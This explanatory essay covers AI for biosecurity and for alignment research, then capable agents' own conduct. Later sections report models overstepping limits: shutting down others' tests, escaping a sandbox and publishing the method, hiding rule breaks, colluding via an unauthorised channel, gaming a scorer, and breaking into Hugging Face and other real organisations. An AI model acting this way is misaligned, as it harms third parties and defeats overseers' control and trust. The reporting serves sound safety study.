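In one case, researchers used AI to expose a weakness in the screening of DNA orders, then helped to repair it. Many laboratories order DNA from specialised companies, which use software to compare each order with known dangerous sequences. The software can stop a dangerous order before the company makes the DNA.

In 2023, Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft were preparing for an AI safety workshop with the biochemist David Baker. According to The Tech (2025), they used AI to redesign a known toxin on a computer and sent the resulting sequences to four DNA companies to test whether their software would flag them. Virtually all of the sequences passed. The software was good at recognising dangerous proteins that exist in nature, but AI could now design versions it didn't recognise.

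The team then worked with the people who make and use the screening software to develop and install fixes, as described in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Science*, 2025). *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, an account of the same project, reports that the updated tools caught an average of 97% of the redesigned sequences that seemed most likely to work. Those sequences were identified by computer prediction, so 97% is not a measured rate for working toxins. The result is still a large improvement on the first test, in which the tools caught almost nothing.

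The repair has lasted so far. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) gave the repaired software a harder test in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*. Two of the four tools did well without further changes, and newer versions of the other two improved. A separate laboratory study with harmless proteins suggested that current design software has trouble producing a protein that both works and escapes the repaired tools. Wittmann and colleagues nevertheless expect this kind of screening to become less effective as design software improves. They want software that predicts what a sequence does instead of comparing it with known dangers, but no such software is ready for use. Researchers have to apply for access to the team's detailed data.

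This defence was unusually easy to repair because the new software only had to reach a limited number of DNA companies, but the software protects people only if those companies use it. On 5 November 2026, the US government issued a policy that requires federally funded life scientists to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that these suppliers must check their customers and use screening software that NIST has tested. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It doesn't apply to privately funded laboratories, and Congress would have to pass a law to include them. NTI, which works on nuclear and biological threats, wants Congress to do so.

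### One attacker and eight billion people

An attacker who needs only one success has an even bigger advantage in biology than in computer security, because a virus spreads from the first victims to other people. Developers can also search their programs for flaws before releasing them, but nobody can redesign the human immune system before an attack.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, worries that many people might want to kill millions, and that if AI makes it easy, one of them eventually will. Transformer quotes his warning alongside a reply from David Manheim, who founded an organisation that researches long-term risks. Manheim thinks people should first ask why there is so little terrorism. Most people don't want to commit it, and those who do rarely have the skill and equipment for a biological attack. Cybercrime, by contrast, pays well and attracts many people.

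Both can be right, because a rare event can become much more likely even if AI gives each attacker only modest help. Suppose that over some period 20 groups try to cause a pandemic, and that each has a 1% chance of success. These numbers are invented, apart from the factor of 1.4, which comes from the trial's estimate for laboratory tasks and might not hold for an attack:

| Situation | Attempts | Chance of success for each | Chance of at least one success |
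|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20 | 1% | 18% |
| AI makes success 1.4 times as likely | 20 | 1.4% | 25% |
| AI also doubles the number of attempts | 40 | 1.4% | 43% |
| As above, but safeguards stop nine in ten | 40 | 0.14% | 5% |

Encouraging more people to try increases the danger more here than making each of them somewhat more skilful. The last row also shows that DNA screening, filters in AI models and police work can reduce the danger considerably without stopping every attempt. The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, but one published way round the safeguards could help all 40 groups at once.

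Defenders have one advantage over their colleagues in computer security. They don't need to protect everybody, because a disease dies out once each patient infects fewer than one other person on average. If each patient would otherwise infect $R$ people and a vaccine prevents a share $e$ of infections, the share of the population that needs it is

$$v = \frac{1 - 1/R}{e}.$$

Once a vaccine that prevents 90% of infections exists, vaccinating 74% of people is enough to stop an outbreak from growing if $R = 3$. If $R = 6$, it takes 93%, which few countries could reach through voluntary vaccination alone.

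### Protection against any airborne virus

Some protections are useful from the first day of an outbreak, whichever virus causes it. A good air filter or a well-fitting mask captures particles whether the virus they carry is engineered or natural. People can use both before officials have identified the disease or researchers have tested a new vaccine.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each patient would infect three others, and that half of all infections happen in schools, offices and other public buildings. If cleaner air prevents three quarters of the infections in those buildings, each patient infects about 1.9 people. If masks then prevent half of the remaining infections, the number falls to 0.94 and the outbreak shrinks. Starting from a single case, the tenth round of infection would bring about 59,000 new cases without any protection, about 540 with cleaner air alone, and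 on average about half a case with both. The effects of partial protections multiply like this as long as the protections work independently.

These measures do little against diseases that spread through water, insects or touch. Masks work only if people wear them, and governments have to buy them in advance. In March 2020, the US stockpile held about 1% of the masks that officials thought a severe pandemic would require. Fitting filters in millions of buildings would take years, though people would immediately have fewer colds and breathe less smoke.

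General preparations like these also suit the danger some experts expect. The bioengineer writing in War on the Rocks thinks that today's AI can help moderately skilled people alter existing viruses but can't invent entirely new ones. If so, the best defence would be the ability to stop pandemics of known viruses. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report on the new American policy, describes a similar view from Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University. She considers DNA screening necessary but only one measure among many, and wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparation, whether the next pandemic is natural or deliberate.

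Governments have begun to spend more on AI itself. Hindustan Times reports that Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab is supposed to speed up research on medicines and vaccines and make sure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon. Better AI could make both tasks more urgent, but governments could start buying air filters and masks now, without any further advance in AI.

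## Can AI speed up the work of making AI safe?

In computer security and biology, people use AI against dangers from other sources, but AI may itself be the greatest danger. Bostrom expected alignment research to go fastest once researchers could study a powerful system and get its help. If AI can do much of the research that makes AI safe, each advance in capability might help protect against the risks it creates. In a 2025 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith called this approach "AI for AI safety".

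### Two loops

Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In the first, AI systems help researchers build more capable AI systems, which then help build the next ones. In the second, people use AI systems that are already safe to get better at handling AI, which lets them safely use more capable systems for the same work. He thinks the first loop could run very fast. If it did while safety research still depended on slow and scarce human researchers, he expects developers would soon have systems nobody could control, unless they slowed the first loop a great deal.

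The second loop works through three "security factors". *Safety progress* is the ability to develop a new level of capability safely. It includes alignment research and measures such as better computer security, which would make it harder for a misaligned AI to copy itself to other machines. *Risk evaluation* is the ability to tell how dangerous a system is, and AI could help by designing tests and making forecasts. *Capability restraint* is the ability to hold back development when necessary. AI might help by finding agreements that rival governments both prefer, or by improving inspections that detect violations.

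Strength in one factor can partly make up for weakness in another. For example, a society that makes little safety progress can still avoid disaster if it measures danger well and stops in time. Without good measurement, a society may not know that it has to stop.

Carlsmith considers automated alignment research the most important use of AI for safety. In a follow-up essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, he writes that he used to ask how hard it would be for human researchers alone to work out how to build a safe superintelligence, and that this was the wrong question. They may only need to build an AI that safely does alignment research as well as the best human experts, and then continue with its help. He thinks this is probably much easier, and it should at least be no harder.

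Others think AI can't help safely until people have made radical progress on alignment themselves. Leahy and colleagues, whom Carlsmith quotes, complain that in plans like his, alignment gets solved somewhere along the way without anyone saying how. Carlsmith accepts that automation might fail, but thinks it would be extremely foolish to give up the most powerful tool available before seriously trying to use it.

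### The favourable zone

The second loop needs systems that are useful but not yet too dangerous. Carlsmith calls this zone the "sweet spot". Systems in it could radically improve the three factors if people can get them to do the work, but people's precautions would stop them from taking power from humanity if they tried. Better precautions therefore widen the zone, and AI can help provide them.

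If people can slow AI development only for a limited time, the best time may be when AI systems are capable enough to help with safety research but can't yet take over. A month of delay during this period would add the work of many capable AI systems to that of human researchers, while a month of delay earlier would allow mostly human research. After this period, researchers would be working with systems that could already take over. Bostrom's advice to develop quickly and then pause follows similar reasoning.

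Carlsmith is far from sure that anyone will benefit from such a zone. It might not exist, because an AI that can help radically may also be able to take over. It might also be so narrow that developers pass through it too quickly. For example, if the zone ends at a capability level 50% above where it starts, developers have about four months in it if capability grows by 10% a month, and about two if it grows by 20%. Even if they stay long enough, they might fail to get useful safety work out of the systems.

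He also doubts that people have a limited capacity for restraint that they should save for the right moment. Early efforts to slow down could make later ones easier, because governments would have had practice. And he thinks people are right to distrust developers who race toward danger while promising to stop at the last moment.

In the comments on the essay, John Wentworth objects that Carlsmith sorts people's worries about future AI, which may not match the problems AI will cause. Wentworth also asks whose safety Carlsmith's model describes, since developers differ in what they can handle and everyone's survival depends on all of them. Carlsmith admits that he may rely too much on the existing debate, but he prefers a simple model to one that includes every complication.

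### A race with invented numbers

A toy race shows what the second loop would have to achieve. It treats capability as a single number, and all the figures are assumptions. The frontier, meaning the most capable system in existence, grows by 10% a month. The highest level that people can handle safely starts 20% above the frontier and grows by 6% a month. With continuous growth, the ratio of the safe level to the frontier after $t$ months is

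$$\frac{S}{F} = 1.2\,e^{(0.06-0.10)t}.$$

It falls to 1 after $\ln 1.2 / 0.04$, or about 4.6 months. From then on, the newest systems are more capable than people can handle. If developers hold the frontier to 5% a month, the safe level pulls ahead and the two never cross. Other assumptions give these results:

| Safe level's initial lead | Frontier growth per month | Safe level growth per month | They cross after |
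|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 6% | 4.6 months |
| 40% | 10% | 6% | 8.4 months |
| 20% | 10% | 8% | 9.1 months |
| 20% | 20% | 12% | 2.3 months |
| 20% | 20% | 6% | 1.3 months |
| 20% | 5% | 6% | never |

In the fourth row, AI doubles the speed of both kinds of research. The crossing comes sooner, but at the same level of capability as before, 58% above the initial frontier. AI that speeds up both equally therefore offers no protection in this race. Safety research has to gain more from AI than capability research does, or somebody has to restrain the frontier.

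Wentworth's question about different developers also applies here. If a careful company holds its systems to 5% a month, it never crosses the line, but a rival that continues at 10% still crosses it after 4.6 months, and the result affects everybody.

Assuming fixed growth rates also leaves out the feedback loops. While the frontier is below the safe level, developers can use their best systems for safety research, and the safe level may rise faster as those systems improve. Once the frontier passes that level, developers can no longer safely use their newest systems for this research, although that is when they most need the help.

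### What AI can do when success is a number

The best evidence that AI can do some of this research comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). It examines ten known faults of AI models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs) and obeying disguised harmful requests.

Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on one fault at a time. Each copy read a survey of earlier research, proposed a way to reduce the fault and wrote it up before seeing any results. It then trained a small open-weight model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the trained model, and the copies could read each other's results before trying again. A run lasted up to 48 hours. The rules barred training on test data or on a stronger model's answers.

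The score is the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that training closes. Chen and colleagues used three to five tests for each fault and combined them with a geometric mean, which penalises methods that fix only some of the problem. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two tests and 10% on a third scores 40%, whereas an ordinary average would give it 57%. They also rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

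According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the AI closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the top method also beat the untrained model on a test that the AI researchers had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. These methods also reduced nearly all the faults in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. Variety in the tests seems to matter, because methods developed against only one test did not work well elsewhere.

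For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety each had up to eight hours to devise a method. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten faults. On all seven, the best AI method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. For deception, Anthropic's headline figures are that the AI closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%, but the 20% is an average over six people's proposals. Anthropic also says the AI's best method performed 20% better than the best human one, so the best human proposal probably closed around 65 to 70% of the gap.

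Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. Unlike the AI, the human researchers could not see how their ideas performed and improve them. The AI's result is also the best of about 150 attempts, so luck inflates it. If scores typically vary by 3 points through chance alone, the top scorer among 150 equally good methods will appear about 8 points better than it is.

They see the result as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose or build the tests, AI searches for promising methods and people refine them. The search cost about $4 an hour for each AI researcher, compared with the $150 an hour they paid the humans. Thirty runs that started from a human idea did about as well as 30 in which the AI chose its own direction.

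The AI mostly improved published methods. For example, 98% of its proposals against sycophancy used one known technique, in which the model learns from its own non-sycophantic answers. This is still useful, because researchers rarely have time to try 150 versions of the same idea. But it doesn't show that AI could find a new approach if all the published ones failed.

The second loop also requires AI to align systems more capable than itself. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 try to align a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions. The best used only about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

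That result is impressive, but Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same simulated conversations that produced the score, whereas in the main experiments those conversations were an independent check. The two models were also close in ability, at 156 and 158 on an index of overall capability, so the result is only weak evidence about what would happen with a much larger gap.

An earlier Anthropic project addressed the similar problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, the project's AI agents outperformed human researchers at this too.

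### What AI can do when nobody can score the answer

Much research has no score that an AI can try to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question was how language models' personas are structured and how well people can control those personas. The other was how to detect when a model that analyses tables is facing unfamiliar data. Researchers who had written the papers were asked to judge the results.

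The agents also used Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and additional money for experiments. They did all the engineering for the research, including hundreds of experiments, with human help only with logistics, including a fix to the software that ran them. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed researchers beforehand, and most expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors.

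But the reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had begun with sensible hypotheses and dropped them after small, weak experiments. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few signals inside the model and, when those failed, concluded that no such signal could work. Both left more than half of their budget for the model unspent.

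An AI reviewer pointed out many of the same problems as the human experts did, and never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, run with different software on one of the questions, failed in similar ways. Two papers are still a very small sample. The reviewers also knew they were reading an AI's work and may have preferred their own approach to the question.

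The same model did well in one study and badly in the other, so the kind of task seems to matter a lot. Chen and colleagues gave it a number to improve and let it retry quickly, while Kirgis and colleagues asked it to decide what was worth trying and when to give up. Newer models showed a similar weakness in the biology test described earlier. They interpreted experiments well but rarely chose the right next one.

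People may therefore have to keep choosing what to study for now. According to The Decoder, Anthropic thinks it is on a path where AI keeps making work more efficient but humans keep control of the work's direction. A company of 100 people could then do the work of 10,000 or more.

### How much AI research AI already does

In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate of how much of its own AI research and development Claude does. The estimate uses a scale from 0 to 5 developed by the research organisation Epoch AI. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, it works without human involvement.

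Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work had reached at least level 3, but none had reached level 5. The estimate is based on Anthropic's internal records, including staff messages. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* adds that the company plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its employees', which might let them check such figures.

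OpenAI has been less systematic. In July it advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues note that the 81-page official report on GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't mention this.

A share of the work is not the same as a gain in speed. If AI does a share $p$ of the work $k$ times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

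$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/k}.$$

Even if Claude finished its 26% share instantly, research would go only 35% faster, assuming that the shares measure time. Help with the other tasks would add to that. Amdahl's law, the formula behind this estimate, also explains why the slowest step becomes so important. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude now produces code faster than Anthropic's staff can review it, so human review has become the bottleneck.

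### Safety research may be harder to check

If checking is the bottleneck, AI will most speed up the work that people can check quickly. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that this puts alignment research at a disadvantage to capability research. Capability researchers can train a model, test it and see whether it has improved. Alignment researchers want to know whether a powerful system would act against people if it could, but they can't safely give it the chance. They have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge what the results mean for the real system.

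Bowkis and colleagues at AISI think human judgement is systematically flawed on such questions. An AI that learns from human approval would therefore make mistakes that people don't notice, even if it wasn't trying to deceive them. They expect these mistakes to be harder to find than those of human researchers, because training removes only the errors that reviewers catch, and some of the remaining errors may be unlike any a human would make. For example, an AI might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to a model that it is being tested for hidden plans.

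Even correct studies can mislead people who combine them badly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system has a 50% chance of being dangerous, and that ten studies each halve the odds. If the studies are independent, the risk falls to about 0.1%. But if all ten rely on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being wrong, and an error in it would make them all worthless, the risk is about 5%. Studies by copies of the same AI are especially likely to share assumptions.

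Other sciences also make such mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an "aether", until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues fear that alignment researchers might not get the chance to correct their mistakes, because a wrong safety assessment could lead a developer to release a system that causes a catastrophe. In the automated research they describe, each generation of AI also helps to assess the next. If every assessment has a 98% chance of being right, the chance that twenty in a row are all right is only 67%.

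Amdahl's law shows how the toy race could change if safety research is harder to check. Suppose that checking takes 10% of the time in capability research and 30% in safety research, and that AI does everything else 20 times as fast. Capability research then speeds up by a factor of 6.9, but safety research by only 3.0. If the frontier previously grew by 2% a month and the safe level by 3%, they now grow by about 13.8% and 9.0%. Safety was slowly extending its 20% lead without AI, but now it loses that lead in less than four months.

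Carlsmith replies by distinguishing three kinds of research. In "number-go-up" research, researchers only ask whether a measurement has improved. In "normal science", they ask whether an experiment was sound and whether a hypothesis fits the data. In "conceptual research", they mostly have to think about the answer, as philosophers do. Capability research includes a lot of number-go-up work, but much alignment research is normal science, which people have a good record of judging.

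He therefore wants to automate experimental alignment research first, then use it to develop better ways of checking the rest. For example, researchers could give non-experts a question that only an expert can answer, let AI help them and see whether they reach the expert's answer. Bowkis and colleagues propose similar experiments. They are less confident about the common idea of checking difficult work by dividing it into smaller questions that people can answer. Some of those questions would still require difficult judgements, and nobody has a good method for combining answers that share the same uncertainties.

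The two rejected papers support half of Carlsmith's reply. They were normal science and experts judged them easily, but the AI was not yet good enough to do the research. Chen and colleagues had more success because they chose faults that already had tests. They point out that AI has nothing to optimise against if a fault is too new or too rare for anyone to have built a test. So the faults that remain after such work may be the ones nobody knows how to measure.

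### The help may come too late

Carlsmith also worries that AI will be able to automate capability research long before it can do the most useful safety work. Alignment is a young field, with few good examples for AI to learn from and few experts to correct its mistakes.

In the toy race, a small delay can decide the outcome. Suppose the frontier grows by 10% a month, while the safe level grows by 2% a month when people do the safety research and 12% when AI does it. With people doing the research, the safe level's initial 20% lead lasts about 2.3 months. If AI takes over the research after two months, the safe level stays ahead, but after three months the frontier has already passed it. Holding the frontier's growth to 5% a month would give researchers about six months before the frontier caught up.

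Long experiments could cause another delay. Chen and colleagues note that some faults may appear only when an AI has worked on a task for days. If each of 150 experiments took three days and five ran at a time, the search would take 90 days instead of two. They don't expect alignment research to stop, but it might advance more slowly than capability research, which gets results sooner.

One reply is that AI can be useful before it can do all of a researcher's work. AI already monitors other models for cheating and sorts through experimental results. Carlsmith suggests that AI might become good enough to help with international agreements before it can do alignment research, or the other way round.

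Anthropic's figures provide weak evidence that AI's role in safety research has not fallen far behind its role in other AI research so far. In one week in July 2026, safety work received about 6% of the computing power for all AI research, but 12% of the computing power for AI-driven research. By this measure, AI drove twice as large a share of safety research as of all AI research, though most AI-driven research was still outside safety. These figures cover only one week at one company, and computing power is a poor measure of progress.

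### Safety progress that is really capability

Some apparent progress on safety may just be progress in capability. *Safetywashing* (2024), by Ren and colleagues, compared dozens of models' safety test scores with their general capabilities. Many of the safety scores correlated closely with general capability and with the computing power used in training. A developer could therefore build a larger model and present its higher safety scores as the result of safety research. Ren and colleagues wanted the field to focus on goals it can measure separately from general capability.

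A close correlation can mean that a fault shrinks without any special effort, for example if more capable models make fewer factual mistakes. But a developer learns little from this about whether the same model would use its abilities to deceive people. Safety researchers can contribute most on faults that stay the same or get worse as models improve.

Researchers can also avoid much of the confusion by comparing a model with itself. Chen and colleagues measured each small model before and after half an hour of training, mostly on data the model had generated. Their capability check rejects methods that make the model less capable but not methods that make it more capable, so it doesn't fully rule out Ren's explanation. Still, such brief training is unlikely to raise a small model's general ability enough to close 85% of a gap in honesty. The check also covers only a few abilities, so the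 training might have damaged others.

Anthropic's figures for computing power may understate the share that goes to safety, whereas safetywashing would overstate it. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, the company counted work as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally, so the true share for safety could be somewhat higher than 6%.

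Safety is harder to separate from capability in the tools that do the research. Anthropic has published the software from Chen's study so that others can use it to align their own models. The same approach works with other targets. In PostTrainBench, one of the tests that Kirgis and colleagues list, AI agents train small models to answer questions better. Carlsmith acknowledges that efforts to automate safety research could speed up capability research too.

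## Can a more capable AI be trusted as the instrument?

An AI agent that hunts for software flaws or runs alignment experiments takes thousands of steps that nobody specified in advance, and some of them can do harm even if everyone involved wants only protection. For example, the agent could try to get round its own safety tests or attack somebody else's network. A vaccine can fail or cause side effects, and a firewall can let an intruder through, but neither takes actions of its own. In the terms of the first example, the AI's own conduct is part of $n$, the yearly hazard that a capability adds.

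This hazard can grow even as developers get better at training their models to behave, because people use a well-behaved and capable model for riskier work.

### Why a better-behaved model can be riskier

In April 2026, Anthropic published a system card, a report on its tests of a model, for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic called the model the best-aligned it had released, by a significant margin and on almost every measure. But it also thought the model probably posed a greater alignment risk than any of its predecessors.

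Anthropic compares a more capable AI to an experienced mountain guide. She is more careful than a novice, but clients hire her for harder climbs, and she can take them to more dangerous places. The added danger may outweigh her added care.

A more capable AI is riskier for three reasons. It does more damage when it acts badly, especially if it is good at breaking into computers. It often solves problems in ways that are hard for an ordinary user to follow. And because it usually does good work, people give it more freedom and watch it less closely. Anthropic reports that its own staff did this with Mythos Preview, and the behavior resembles Peltzman's theory that drivers take more risks in safer cars.

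Anthropic saw a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with earlier versions of the model. In one, a researcher asked the model to end a single test, and it shut down similar tests that other people were running, despite a specific warning to be careful. In another, a tester told it to try to escape from an isolated computer. It succeeded, then published details of its method on public websites without being asked. In fewer than one in 100,000 interactions, early versions broke a rule, apparently knowingly, and tried to hide it. Anthropic found no clear case of this in the final version. It believes the model was trying to finish its tasks by unacceptable means and had no hidden goal.

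Anthropic admits that it didn't know how risky the early versions were when its staff started using them. For the first time, it had kept a new model off its internal coding tools for 24 hours of alignment tests, but these did not reveal the problem. The automated tests are poor at imitating long sessions on networked computers, which is where the incidents happened. Every version scored as safer than the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, on tests that looked only at the model's choices, so a developer relying on those tests alone would have concluded that the risk had fallen.

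Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rates the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models". It separately estimates how likely the model is to attempt something harmful and how likely an attempt is to succeed despite monitoring and security. Better alignment makes attempts rarer, but greater capability makes them more likely to succeed. If attempts became half as common but three times as likely to succeed, there would be 50% more successful attempts.

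Anthropic concludes that to keep risk low, developers have to improve their precautions faster as models become more capable. Among other dangers, it considers whether a model could deliberately do poor safety research, undermine a particular study or tamper with the data that trains its successors. Anthropic sees almost no sign that Mythos Preview is inclined to do any of these things, but they would be failures in the work that Carlsmith hopes to give AI.

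### Ten times the work, five times the damage

Suppose an older model fails badly in one task out of 1,000 and a newer one in one out of 10,000. Because the newer model is so much better, people give it ten times as many tasks, and because it is more capable, each failure does five times as much damage. If people give a model $N$ tasks a year, a share $p$ of them fail and each failure costs $d$, the expected damage is

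$$D = N\,p\,d.$$

With invented amounts of money, the two models compare like this:

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks a year | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Failure rate | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Failures a year | 100 | 100 |
| Damage per failure | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| Expected damage a year | $1 million | $5 million |
| Expected damage per task | $10 | $5 |

The newer model fails a tenth as often, but total damage rises fivefold, from $1 million to $5 million. Its failure rate would have to fall to one in 50,000 to keep the damage at $1 million.

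Anyone choosing a model for a single job should still prefer the newer one, because the expected damage per task has halved. Society may also be better off overall. If each task is worth $100, the value of the work rises by $90 million, from $10 million to $100 million, while the damage rises by only $4 million.

That reasoning doesn't work for irreparable damage. Suppose one in 100,000 of the older model's failures leads to an existential catastrophe, a hazard of 0.1% a year. If each of the newer model's failures is five times as likely to do so, the hazard is 0.5% a year. The invented society at the start faced only 0.30% a year from pandemics and war together, so it would be worse off with the newer model than with no AI, even if the model eliminated both risks.

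Less supervision makes the comparison worse. If people used to catch 90% of failures before they did any harm, but catch only 50% of the newer model's because they check its work less often, the damage rises 25-fold instead of fivefold. They would have to catch 98% to keep the damage from rising at all.

Very low failure rates are also hard to confirm. By the statistical rule used for vaccine trials, a developer who sees no failures in 10,000 tests can conclude only that the rate is probably below about one in 3,300. Confirming a rate below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 tests without a failure, and the tests would have to resemble real use.

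### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, to decide what safeguards they needed. It ran them as agents in supposedly isolated environments and switched off some of the usual safeguards to find out the most they could do. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got onto the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research network and systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the agents used a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol.

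OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, out of tens of thousands, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel. About 700 took part in the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed, so they looked for a general way to fool the program that scored them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked.

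The attack could not have improved the agents' scores. Many of them already had the answers but wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had got them. Nobody told them to attack a company. They kept trying to pass a test, and the investigators found no sign that their purpose was to harm Hugging Face.

OpenAI examined this persistence in its technical report. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, but these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. Agents were also more likely to join in when they had more time to reason. Developers can't simply remove this persistence, because it also allows a model to work on a hard research problem for days.

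The agents also influenced each other. METR looked at 533 agents that had used the channel for at least four hours before the attack started, and more than 90% of them soon joined the attack. Agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, then took part anyway to help the group. A few refused, and some tried to stop others from copying private data. Testing one agent at a time could miss this behaviour. Even if each agent had only a one in 1,000 chance of starting an attack like this by itself, there would be a 70% chance that at least one of 1,200 would, and others could then follow.

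Here a safety test created the danger. Switching off a model's safeguards makes a test of its dangerous abilities more accurate, but also makes an escape more harmful, and this problem gets worse as models improve. Without such tests, developers would not know what their models could do, so the tests need much stronger isolation.

People at OpenAI also made mistakes. One team noticed some of the unauthorised communication in late May. In late June, staff traced suspicious activity to a cyber test and decided they didn't need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises these missed chances. The agents' activity at Hugging Face ended on 13 July, but OpenAI didn't detect anything suspicious until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly announced the break-in.

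### Other tests that reached real targets

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Paganini's *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (2026) explains that the targets should have been fictional, but somebody had set up the tests wrongly. The three models involved each behaved differently once there was evidence that the targets were real.

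A model that attacks a target it takes to be fictional is doing what the testers asked. To be safe, it also has to notice when the target is real and stop. Developers can't assume that every model will do this just because one did. They also can't rely on victims to report failures. Chan (2026), in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*, reports that two of the three affected organisations had not noticed the intrusion.

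*What Anthropic’s July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, a commentary by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found problems in six, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, the chance of at least one such failure is 4% in 1,000 runs and 99% in 100,000. The rate depends on both the models' conduct and human mistakes in setting up the tests.

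AISI's *Incident Report* describes a similar incident in late July. AISI had given agents live internet access and disabled some safety filters to see what they could do. Some then took sustained action against real people and organisations without AISI's approval. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI found 19 actions outside the scope of the test in 10 of 122 runs. The tests covered seven models, but 17 of the actions came from Claude Mythos 5. One agent targeted a software maintainer, who rejected the code it offered. AISI considered this its clearest example so far of sustained, possibly deceptive behaviour towards a real person without specific instructions. AISI's technical report, quoted in Willison (2026), says that the attempts failed and that AISI knows of no real-world harm.

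The share of affected runs was 8%, roughly 2,000 times the share in Anthropic's review, but the two figures measure different things. Most of Anthropic's runs probably gave the model no reason or opportunity to reach a real target, while AISI ran two cyber challenges under permissive conditions. The count for Mythos 5 also doesn't prove that it has worse intentions than other models, because a more capable model may get further with a task and so have more opportunities to overstep.

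Out-Law, a legal news service, reports that AISI hadn't explicitly told the agents what they must not do on the internet. Clearer instructions might have prevented some of the actions. But a company that hires a person to test its security doesn't expect to have to tell them not to deceive strangers, and nobody can list every forbidden action in advance. AISI's network monitoring and a careful person who rejected the code limited the damage here, and neither safeguard depended on the AI behaving well.

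### Evidence that conduct is improving

Developers have made measurable progress. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview helped with misuse less than half as often as Opus 4.6, without refusing more harmless requests. Deceptive behaviour also fell by more than half. In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 behaved about as well as Opus 4.8, slightly worse than Mythos Preview and better than all other earlier Claude models. Mythos 5 also had the best result so far on an outside test of whether malicious instructions hidden in the material a model reads can hijack it. But it still sometimes acted recklessly or destructively.

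So behavior doesn't improve with every release, although the long-term trend is good. Anthropic (2026) still rates the alignment risk of Mythos 5 as "very low", after correcting a summary that had called it "low". A month later, the same model accounted for most of AISI's incidents. A model can behave well on average and still occasionally fail badly, especially when testers have removed some of its safeguards, and none of the incidents came close to a catastrophe. However, Anthropic is rating its own product, and the difference between "low" and "very low" is hard to interpret without numbers.

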